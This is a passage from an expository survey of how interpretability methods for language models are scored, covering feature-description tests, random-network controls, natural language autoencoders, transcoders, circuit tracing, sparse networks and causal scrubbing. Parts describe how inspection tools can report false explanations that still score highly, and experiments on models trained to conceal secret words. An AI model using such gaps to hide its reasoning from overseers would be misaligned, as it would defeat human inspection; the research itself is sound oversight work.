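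These scores come from equal numbers of active and inactive passages. In ordinary text, a feature of this kind is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000, so a predictor that always answered "inactive" would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Balancing the passages prevents this, but a high score on balanced passages doesn't mean that a description can reliably identify active passages in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 10,000, and a description gives the right answer for 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones. Its detection score is 90%. In a million ordinary passages, it would correctly pick out 90 of the 100 active ones, but it would also pick out about 100,000 inactive ones, so more than 99.9% of its picks would be wrong.

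The active passages can also mislead. When Paulo and colleagues showed the describing model only the strongest activations, it wrote narrow descriptions that missed many weaker activations. A test that also used only the strongest activations would not have revealed this. Drawing examples from the whole range fixed the problem but sometimes made the descriptions too vague to be informative.

The score also depends on what the predictor has already learned. Given the same descriptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B. Paulo and colleagues tried to isolate the description's contribution by measuring how much better a model predicts a passage with the description than with a fixed dummy text, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings.

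It is hard to name a best result for 2025 or 2026. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a July 2026 paper covering simulation, detection and fuzzing, finds that choices about the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in scores. If one group reports a score of 0.9 and another reports 0.8, the difference may come more from their prompts than from their explanations.

### Good descriptions of random networks

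A more basic problem appears when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They did the same for copies whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder and computed fuzzing scores for the descriptions.

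In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, though still better than a control in which each token was fed in as different random numbers every time it appeared. The control scored close to chance.

The control suggests why. In an ordinary random network, a word such as "nature" always enters as the same list of numbers, and it remains distinct from other words as it passes through the random weights. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a direction that is active only on "nature". The description "the word 'nature'" is simple and true, so it gets an excellent score. The test correctly measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active, but it doesn't show whether the network learned anything in order to produce that feature.

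Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguishes trained networks from random ones. They calculated how widely each feature's activations spread over different tokens. The spread stays low in random networks but grows in the later layers of trained networks, as features come to depend less on particular words.

Several researchers thought the result was better evidence about the scoring than about sparse autoencoders. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest kind to describe. Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights and also found many single-token features, but its researchers could not make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues largely agree that autoencoders may well find more in trained networks than in random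 ones. They claim only that a high average score does not show that they do.

Randomising part of the autoencoder instead of the network gives a similar result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders and 0.87 for partly random ones. Training the random part as well added just 0.03, so a score of 0.90 does not by itself show that the network is almost completely understood.

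### Turning activations into text

A newer method describes everything in the activations at a single token, rather than when one feature is active. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns the activations from one layer into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original activations from those paragraphs alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the second model is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the text directly.

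Training rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor do well. The score is the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

Always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Such a score shows that the text contains enough information for this particular reconstructor to rebuild most of the activation, but not that the text is true. Suppose a verbalizer for the six-weight network always gets the direction backwards. For a = 5 and b = 3, the activations are 2 and 0, and the verbalizer writes "b exceeds a by 2". The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so it learns to turn that sentence into 2 and 0. The pair explains 100% of the variance even though every sentence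 is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does.

As a precaution, Anthropic's researchers taught both models to work with Claude-written summaries of the input text before the main training, then penalised the verbalizer during that training for departing from the summaries' style. They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so the information does not seem to depend on odd word choices or the order of the points. But these checks cannot detect a consistent falsehood, because a false statement such as "b exceeds a by 2" is just as informative when translated into French.

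*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with almost exactly this outcome. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One began with Claude's normal summaries, and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After the initial stage, the first autoencoder explained 61% of the variance and the second 33%. By the end of training, they explained 70% and 68%, yet Claude judged 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims to be implausible.

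The normal autoencoder also did poorly, with only 7.6% of its claims plausible, down from 21% before the main training. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. 64% of its claims about the theme of a text and 24% of those about details were true, although it explained only 61% of the variance. Across these three cases, the share of variance explained was a poor guide to whether the claims were true.

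The researchers suggest two reasons false text can work so well. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when instructed to lie, and that word may be the most useful part of the text. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about the last token, still reached 67%. Second, the false statements may vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

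They also added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's summaries. Training removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, because it was the same every time and so took up space without giving the reconstructor any information. Training therefore removes claims that don't help reconstruction, but it can keep false claims, many of which are useful for it.

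Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the explanations one at a time and found that losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction slightly more, on average, than losing a false one. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading the explanations for themes and checking anything important by another method. In one such check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation of a half-written poem, and used the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited explanations to alter the model's activations. The model then ended its rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

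### Predictions that need no look inside

Even a true explanation may add nothing to what is already in the input. For example, the activations at a word in a passage about greyhounds will contain information about dogs, but the passage already contains that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all the tasks they used to measure how informative their explanations were. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier tools that answer questions about activations, and found that a model that saw only the input text could match the performance of one of them.

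A fair test needs a fact that is in the activations but not in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a different secret word, and gave all three the same prompt. The verbalizer produced three different answers. These could not have come from the prompt or from the verbalizer's training, which used only the original model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder loses little accuracy on lightly retrained copies of its model, which makes this kind of transfer possible.

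Anthropic's own demonstration is more ambiguous. Its researchers studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The verbalizer sometimes named the study in response to prompts that did not mention it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so the name may have come from the copied training rather than from the activations.

### Replacing components with code

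A program relies less on the reader's knowledge than a sentence does. Huang and colleagues noted that more than 30% of GPT-4's neuron descriptions contained the phrase "related to". The description "pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza, and a predictor's score depends partly on which reading it uses. Huang and colleagues suggested using a programming language instead. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) partly does this, using a structured language to describe features.

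*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces attention heads with programs. A head that always attends to the previous token, for example, needs only a very short program. The researchers measured how closely each program matched its head, then swapped programs into the running model, starting with the closest matches. They could replace 30–40% of the heads without significantly reducing the model's accuracy on a range of multiple-choice tasks.

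They also measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. As a control, they replaced heads with programs from the wrong category. Replacing just 5–10% of the heads this way raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, an increase in loss of about 3.5 bits per token. Perplexity rose much more slowly with the matching programs, so the programs capture something specific about the heads they replace.

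This control is fairly easy to beat, though, because a wrong program can harm the model's performance. Replacing each head's output with its average would be a harder baseline, since some heads may contribute little to that performance. The multiple-choice results also depend on the model's original accuracy, because a model that scores near chance has little accuracy to lose. The researchers replaced the best-matched heads first, so the 30–40% they could replace were the easiest to write programs for.

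## Swapping in a readable substitute and measuring the loss

Researchers can replace part of a network with a second network trained to imitate it, rather than with a program they write themselves. The second network is trained under constraints meant to make its activations easier to read. Researchers then measure how much worse the model predicts text with the replacement in place.

### Three kinds of substitute

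The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. A sparse autoencoder usually imitates the residual stream at one layer. Its encoder turns the list x into a much longer list z of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is one entry in the dictionary. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty that pushes most activations to zero:

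training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

Suppose x has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could write x = (3, 4) as 3 times the first entry plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the version with one active feature. If that feature is mostly active on legal text, a researcher might label it "legal text". The design is based on the hope that a single passage contains only a few of the many concepts found across all text, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*.

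To splice the autoencoder in, researchers run the original network up to the chosen layer, replace x with x̂, and then run the remaining layers.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not how the network computed them. A feature typically mixes many MLP units, each with its own ReLU, which makes it hard to trace how one feature produces another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore explored transcoders in 2024. A transcoder takes the same input as one of the model's MLPs and learns to predict that MLP's output, using many more units but activating only a few at a time. Because the transcoder replaces the MLP's computation, researchers can calculate how strongly one feature feeds into another by multiplying weights.

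A cross-layer transcoder has features at every layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and helps to predict the MLP's output there and at every later layer:

predicted MLP output at layer L = sum over all layers l up to L of W(l→L) × a(l)

where a(l) is the list of feature activations at layer l, and W(l→L) contains the weights from those features to the output at layer L. If a model repeats the same information in seven layers, one cross-layer feature can account for all seven.

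### How the baseline sets the score

The usual score for a substitute is the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

The spliced loss is the model's loss with the substitute in place, and the ablated loss is its loss when researchers overwrite the same activations with uninformative values, such as zeros. A perfect substitute scores 100%, and one no better than the ablation scores 0%.

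For example, suppose a model has an original loss of 3.00 bits per token and a loss of 3.25 with the substitute spliced in. If ablation raises the loss to 8.00, the substitute recovers (8.00 − 3.25) / (8.00 − 3.00) = 95% of the increase. If a gentler ablation raises the loss only to 4.00, the same substitute recovers (4.00 − 3.25) / (4.00 − 3.00) = 75%, even though the spliced model predicts text equally well in both cases.

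Zeroing the residual stream is about as harsh as an ablation can be, because it leaves the later layers with no information about the text. Even a poor substitute can therefore score well by comparison. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made this objection in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the network. For each token, they kept only the k largest feature activations and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising activations. Measured against zeroing, this autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. But GPT-4 with the autoencoder spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

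These two figures are compatible because the last small reductions in a language model's loss take a lot of computing power. In the invented example, a model might need ten times as much training to reach 3.00 as to reach 3.25. The substitute would then recover 95% of the loss but only match a model given a tenth of the training. Gao and colleagues' measure avoids an arbitrary choice of ablation, but it requires knowing how loss falls with computing power in that family of models. The spliced GPT-4 also may not have the same abilities as the smaller model, since two models with equal losses can make different mistakes.

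A perfect score can also be worthless. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own dictionary entry. It would reconstruct every activation exactly with one active feature per token, but it would be a lookup table with no structure to understand.

More recent papers tend to report reconstruction error, which also depends on a choice of baseline. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report an error of 16.2% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on a model with 7 billion weights. They divide the squared error by the error of always guessing zero, whereas Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the average. Suppose that an activation takes the values 9, 10 and 11, and a substitute always outputs their average,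 10. Its error is 100% by Gao and colleagues' measure but 0.7% by Der, Kamath and Thompson's.

Even with the same baseline, two substitutes with equal errors can lose different information. Deshpande (2026) proves this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* using activations of two numbers. One reconstruction distorts the first number and the other distorts the second by the same amount, so their errors and sparsity are equal, but each is better for a different purpose. Deshpande then trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small to preserve whatever a simple linear formula could read from the activations. They distorted these readings 10.6–11.4% less than ordinary autoencoders with matched reconstruction error, but did worse on a standard test in which the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence received something.

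### Circuit Tracing

Most of these scores come from replacing one layer, but *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced every MLP in a model at once with a cross-layer transcoder, leaving the attention heads in place. The team, at Anthropic, used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

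With all its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To leave out trivial predictions, Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text might well be higher. Separate transcoders for each layer matched the original less often, as did the model's own MLP units with their weaker activations set to zero.

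Because the substitute gives a different answer from the original half the time, Ameisen and colleagues built a corrected version for each prompt they studied. They ran the original model on the prompt, recorded the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction, and added that difference back as a fixed error term. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, the error term is 2. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the match is not evidence of understanding, because it would occur however bad the transcoder was.

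The researchers then drew the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another. An error term has arrows going out but none coming in, so nothing in the graph explains it.

Ameisen and colleagues used two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. Suppose that an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term. The feature in turn gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error term. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt, which here is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score gives partial credit. It averages the explained share of each node's direct inputs, giving more weight to nodes with more influence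 on the output:

completeness = (1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.80) = 0.78

Ameisen and colleagues report real scores close to these for a prompt about interviews with patent examiners. The graph for this prompt had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Separate transcoders usually produce longer chains of features, and error terms can enter at every extra step.

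Full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an invented acronym, the trade-off looked like this:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for training these transcoders, reports higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The replacement score was about 0.8 and the completeness score about 0.95, and the transcoders explained 70–80% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs. Both models are smaller than Haiku, and the scores depend on the prompts, so the higher scores do not show that anyone understands these models better than Anthropic's researchers understand Haiku.

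*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on Haiku, estimates that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Although this estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, it may be the most useful number in either paper because it is the only one that depends on a person having learned something.

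One of Lindsey and colleagues' successes was a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, the model produced "Sacramento".

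Some failures show up in the scores. Haiku refused a disguised request for malware, but almost all the nodes on the words of the request were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal.

Other failures may not lower the scores. Suppose that a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word in particular, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. A graph could therefore get a high completeness score while leaving out the step that matters.

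The scores also don't measure whether people have understood the features correctly. Ameisen and colleagues checked their own understanding of features for two-digit addition, where they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 possible sums. They had mislabelled many features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. For instance, they had taken one feature to represent sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Correcting the label changed none of the scores. They expect such mistakes to be more common with features for subtler matters, such as refusals, whose activity nobody can plot in full.

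### Compounding errors, shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

A substitute that works well in one layer may work badly when used in many layers at once. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs. If replacing each one left the top prediction unchanged 96% of the time, and the errors were independent, replacing all of them would leave it unchanged only 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 50% of the time. Real errors are not independent and may do more damage, because the transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, and errors from earlier layers give the later transcoders inputs unlike any in their training.

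The local replacement model matches the original model exactly until someone changes an activation. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and much worse at predicting their size.

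A substitute can also produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. Suppose one layer of a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and the next turns "Texas" into "the South". A faithful transcoder would need two active features, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single Dallas feature that writes "Texas" to the first layer's output and "the South" to the second's. It reproduces both outputs perfectly with fewer active features, so the sparsity penalty favours it. But if someone changes "Texas" to "California" between the two layers, the original model outputs "the West" while the substitute still outputs "the South".

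Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible real case. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same, the shorter graph leaves out that interaction.

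The researchers tested their graphs by switching off features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs are roughly right over short distances. It is weaker evidence about long chains, because the way the researchers switch features off almost guarantees that a feature's direct effects will match the graph, so only its indirect effects are a real test.

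Finally, a substitute may fail on inputs unlike those used to build or test it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on strings of balanced brackets and on completing computer code. They then simplified the models' activations, for example by grouping similar ones or keeping only a few directions. The simplified models matched the originals well on data like the training data, but less well on tests of generalisation. They sometimes failed where the originals generalised correctly, but could also generalise better than the originals, so anyone who studied only the simplified version would have overestimated the original.

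*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that computes an easy property of its input and a hard one. When only the two directions in which its activations varied most were kept, the network still identified the easy property perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance. The two-direction version would have scored perfectly on a test set where the easy property was enough. Sparse autoencoders carry a similar risk, since squared error rewards them for reconstructing large variations accurately even if the model relies on small ones.

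A broad range of test data reduces this risk but can't remove it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the original's. Even a simple change in the inputs can raise the error. Der and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder had an error of 16.2% on single tokens, but 35.5% on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation.

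### Interference weights

An attribution graph explains a model's behaviour on one prompt. To explain its behaviour in general, researchers would prefer to read the connections between features directly, since those stay the same for every prompt. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights.

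They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and multiplied the model's matrices together to get one number, which they call a virtual weight, for each direct connection, such as from an input token to a possible next token. The resulting model has about 331 million virtual weights, and with an error term for the transcoder it computes exactly what the original does. Nearly all of its parts have simple meanings, because they are tokens, positions in the text or transcoder features.

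Many of the connections make no sense, however. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. The model gets the right answer because "E" is the only token that every path scores fairly highly, whereas each of these other tokens gets a high score from only one path.

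Turner and colleagues call connections like the one to "utions" interference weights. They arise because thousands of tokens and features share a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. The three-entry dictionary from earlier has the same problem, with three directions and only two numbers. If one part of a network writes 5 × (1, 0), a part that reads along the direction (0.6, 0.8) picks up 5 × 0.6 = 3, although no part has written (0.6, 0.8).

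The researchers measured each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and it was harmful. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size removed "utions" from the top and moved "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. Size is not always misleading, since the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text pointed to sensible continuations, such as the Chinese full stop.

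Removing the least effective 85% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.1 bits per token. The loss recovered was about 98.6%, measured against random guessing among the model's 4,096 tokens. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million virtual weights, 17 times the number of weights in the original model. When Turner and colleagues cut the number of virtual weights to roughly the number of weights in the original, performance became much worse.

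They doubt that a better way of choosing weights would help much, because nearly half of those they sampled had a positive average effect, however small. They estimate that keeping 99% of the total benefit would take about 14% of the weights, and keeping 90% about 2.4%. They think looking for better units than tokens and transcoder features is more promising. For example, if the model treats all nouns alike in some respect, one connection from "noun" could replace thousands from individual words. For now, a one-layer model with an almost perfect loss recovered is still far too large for anyone to read.

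### Networks trained to be sparse

Researchers can avoid some of this by changing the original network instead of replacing parts of it afterwards. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so researchers have much less to trace.

For each of several simple tasks, the OpenAI researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by keeping more connections. When they instead deleted only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. A circuit that passes both tests is sufficient for the task and necessary for the model to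 do it well.

The comparison between models with a similar loss doesn't show how much capability is lost to sparsity. As Turner and colleagues summarise the results, making the weights sparser makes a model easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models offer a better trade-off. Sparse models are therefore useful to study, but a company that wanted the most capable model it could afford would not train one this way.

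Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the OpenAI experiment and found that circuits can be small and easy to interpret without being faithful to the model's computation. Drori warns against judging such work only by how small a circuit is for a given loss. Removing parts of the model selects whatever still produces the right answers, and the whole model may have produced them differently.

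Understanding a sparse model does not explain a dense one, since the two may do the same task differently, as the hand-written and trained adders did. The OpenAI researchers try to connect the two with what they call bridges. Starting from an existing dense model, they train a sparse one alongside linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. The training aims for good predictions even when text is processed by some layers of one model and some of the other. The sparse model is then a kind of substitute for the dense one, with the same weaknesses as other substitutes. A low loss on the mixed paths shows that the two models' activations carry similar information at each layer, but the layers may still compute it differently.

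*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers one at a time, far more than in dense models, including a dense version trained on the same children's stories. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which raises the share of the whole network that has an explanation. That is fair in one sense, because a missing connection needs no further explanation. But it means this overall share rises automatically as a network gets sparser, even if people understand no more of the remaining weights.

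## Checking a proposed circuit by shuffling activations

Deleting everything outside a circuit tests whether the remaining parts are enough for a task, but not what any of them does. In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to test both in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Causal scrubbing is based on the idea that if a component treats two inputs as equivalent, its activation on one should work just as well on the other. The method swaps as many activations as the explanation allows, all at once, and measures how much worse the network performs.

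### Which swaps a hypothesis permits

A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's components, a smaller graph of the steps they supposedly carry out, and a map that assigns each step to a component. Any component without a step is supposed to be irrelevant.

Chan and colleagues describe a network that takes three numbers. Components A, B and C read the numbers and feed into D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is, and that C and the third number are irrelevant.

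To score the hypothesis on the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm works backwards from the output. At least one of the first two numbers is above 3, so it draws a random input for which this is also true, such as (8, 0, 4). A and B must now match (8, 0, 4) instead of (5, 6, 7). A can take its activation from any input whose first number is above 3, B from any whose second number is 3 or less, and C from any input. The algorithm then makes swaps one level further down. If the draw for A is (9, 2, 1), A keeps the 9, but its other two numbers come from another random input, because the hypothesis implies that they don't matter to A.

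D computes its answer from fragments of several inputs, none of which has to be (5, 6, 7). The loss compares this answer with the correct one for (5, 6, 7), and the algorithm averages the loss over many random draws. If the hypothesis is right, this average should match the original network's average loss. But suppose B actually checks whether the second number is above 5. An input with 4 as its second number could then supply B's activation where the hypothesis requires a "yes", and D would give the wrong answer whenever A's check also failed.

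Swapping in activations from other inputs has an advantage over setting activations to zero or to their average, because those methods can push a network into states it never normally enters. Chan and colleagues imagine a network with a backup component that takes over when the main one is inactive. Zeroing the main component would activate the backup, making the main component look unimportant. Swapping in the main component's activation from a different input would not activate the backup, so the network's performance would drop.

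### The bracket checker

Redwood's researchers first applied the method to a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. The model takes a string of up to 40 round brackets and predicts whether they balance, as they do in "(())()". It is right on 99.99% of random strings.

A string of brackets is balanced if it passes two checks. It must contain as many opening brackets as closing ones, and, counting from the right, the opening brackets must never outnumber the closing ones. The string "())(" passes the first check but fails the second because nothing closes its last bracket. The researchers believed, from earlier work on the model, that two heads perform the first check and a third performs the second. They thought a head in the first layer supplies the information for both checks by computing the proportion of opening brackets from each position to the end of the string.

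They measured the loss recovered, using as a baseline the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the strings. (These losses use natural logarithms instead of base 2.)

| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no swaps | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Which heads make which check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the counting heads get their input | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
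| The same, plus how the nesting head gets its input | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of the above | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a shorter account of the same work, concludes that the hypothesis is "subtly incorrect in several ways". The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because each added detail permits more swaps. The nesting head is affected most, because the algorithm draws a separate string for each of up to 40 positions and a single misleading activation can make the head output "unbalanced". If 5% of the activations were misleading, a balanced string of 40 brackets would avoid them only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13).

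Other mistakes barely affect the score. The first version of the hypothesis, in which the counting heads checked only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, recovered 88%. Adding that they also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket raised this to 93%. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody who saw only the 88% would have known that something was missing. They also fed the counting heads the first-layer head's output on a completely random string. The score dropped only from 88% to 84%, so the claim about what information that head passes to them accounts for just four points.

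### A constant guess beats the explanation

A score of 72% sounds respectable. But 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored the brackets and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

This is less than half of 1.22. On the same scale, the constant guess recovers 87% of the loss, which is more than two of the four hypotheses in the table recover.

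The baseline makes this possible. Shuffling the answers leaves the model as confident as before but often wrong, and the loss is much higher for confident mistakes than for a calibrated prediction of 26%. The same thing happens with the six-weight network from the first section. Over its 100 pairs of numbers, shuffling the correct distances gives an average squared error of 11.22, while always guessing the average distance, 3.3, gives 5.61. The constant guess therefore recovers half the loss. The hypothesis that only the first unit matters recovers about 1.5%, although that unit alone gives the right answer for 55 of the pairs.

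In a comment, one of the Redwood researchers compared the model's loss after the swaps with that of a constant guess. The researcher conceded that this comparison belonged in the original write-up, but argued that the explanation was still meaningful. Causal scrubbing preserves the normal variation in the activations, so the model stays very confident even when the swaps make it wrong. The researcher expected that simply rescaling the model's outputs would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. This is plausible, since the model was still right 82% of the time after the swaps, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74% of the time. Another commenter replied that nobody else should be expected to care about such scores without a very thorough justification.

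The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction". Its purpose is to compare hypotheses about the same model. The baseline is the loss obtained by assuming the model's inputs and outputs are unrelated.

### Induction in a small language model

The second application was to a two-layer language model with attention heads but no MLPs. The model reads "Dursley" as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If the name has already appeared in a text, "ley" is a good prediction after another "urs". Researchers call predicting repeated text in this way induction. In the standard account, a first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "ley" stores the fact that "urs" came before it. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer uses this to find that position and copies "ley" to the output.

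An attention head matches a query from the current position against keys from the positions it can read, and copies values mostly from those that match best. In the simple account, the queries and values come straight from the tokens, and the keys come from the head that copies the previous token. Chan and colleagues shuffled everything else. Doing this for the queries alone recovered 51% of the loss, for the keys alone 79% and for the values alone 90%, but doing it for all three together recovered only 35%. These percentages are not comparable with those for the bracket checker, because the baseline here was the model with its induction heads reading an unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213.

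The researchers then improved the account step by step. Letting the induction heads use the average behaviour of all the first-layer heads raised the score to 62%, and including the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Three first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token, which has the same effect as attending to the current token. Accounting for this raised the score to 86%. The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". Adding a rough rule for such cases raised the score to 89%.

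Leaving the irregular heads unshuffled gave an even higher score, 91%, but explained less about them. At the extreme, a hypothesis in which everything matters permits no swaps, so it always scores 100%. A score therefore means little without some idea of how specific the hypothesis is. Chan and colleagues prefer more specific hypotheses, other things being equal, but do not define a measure of specificity.

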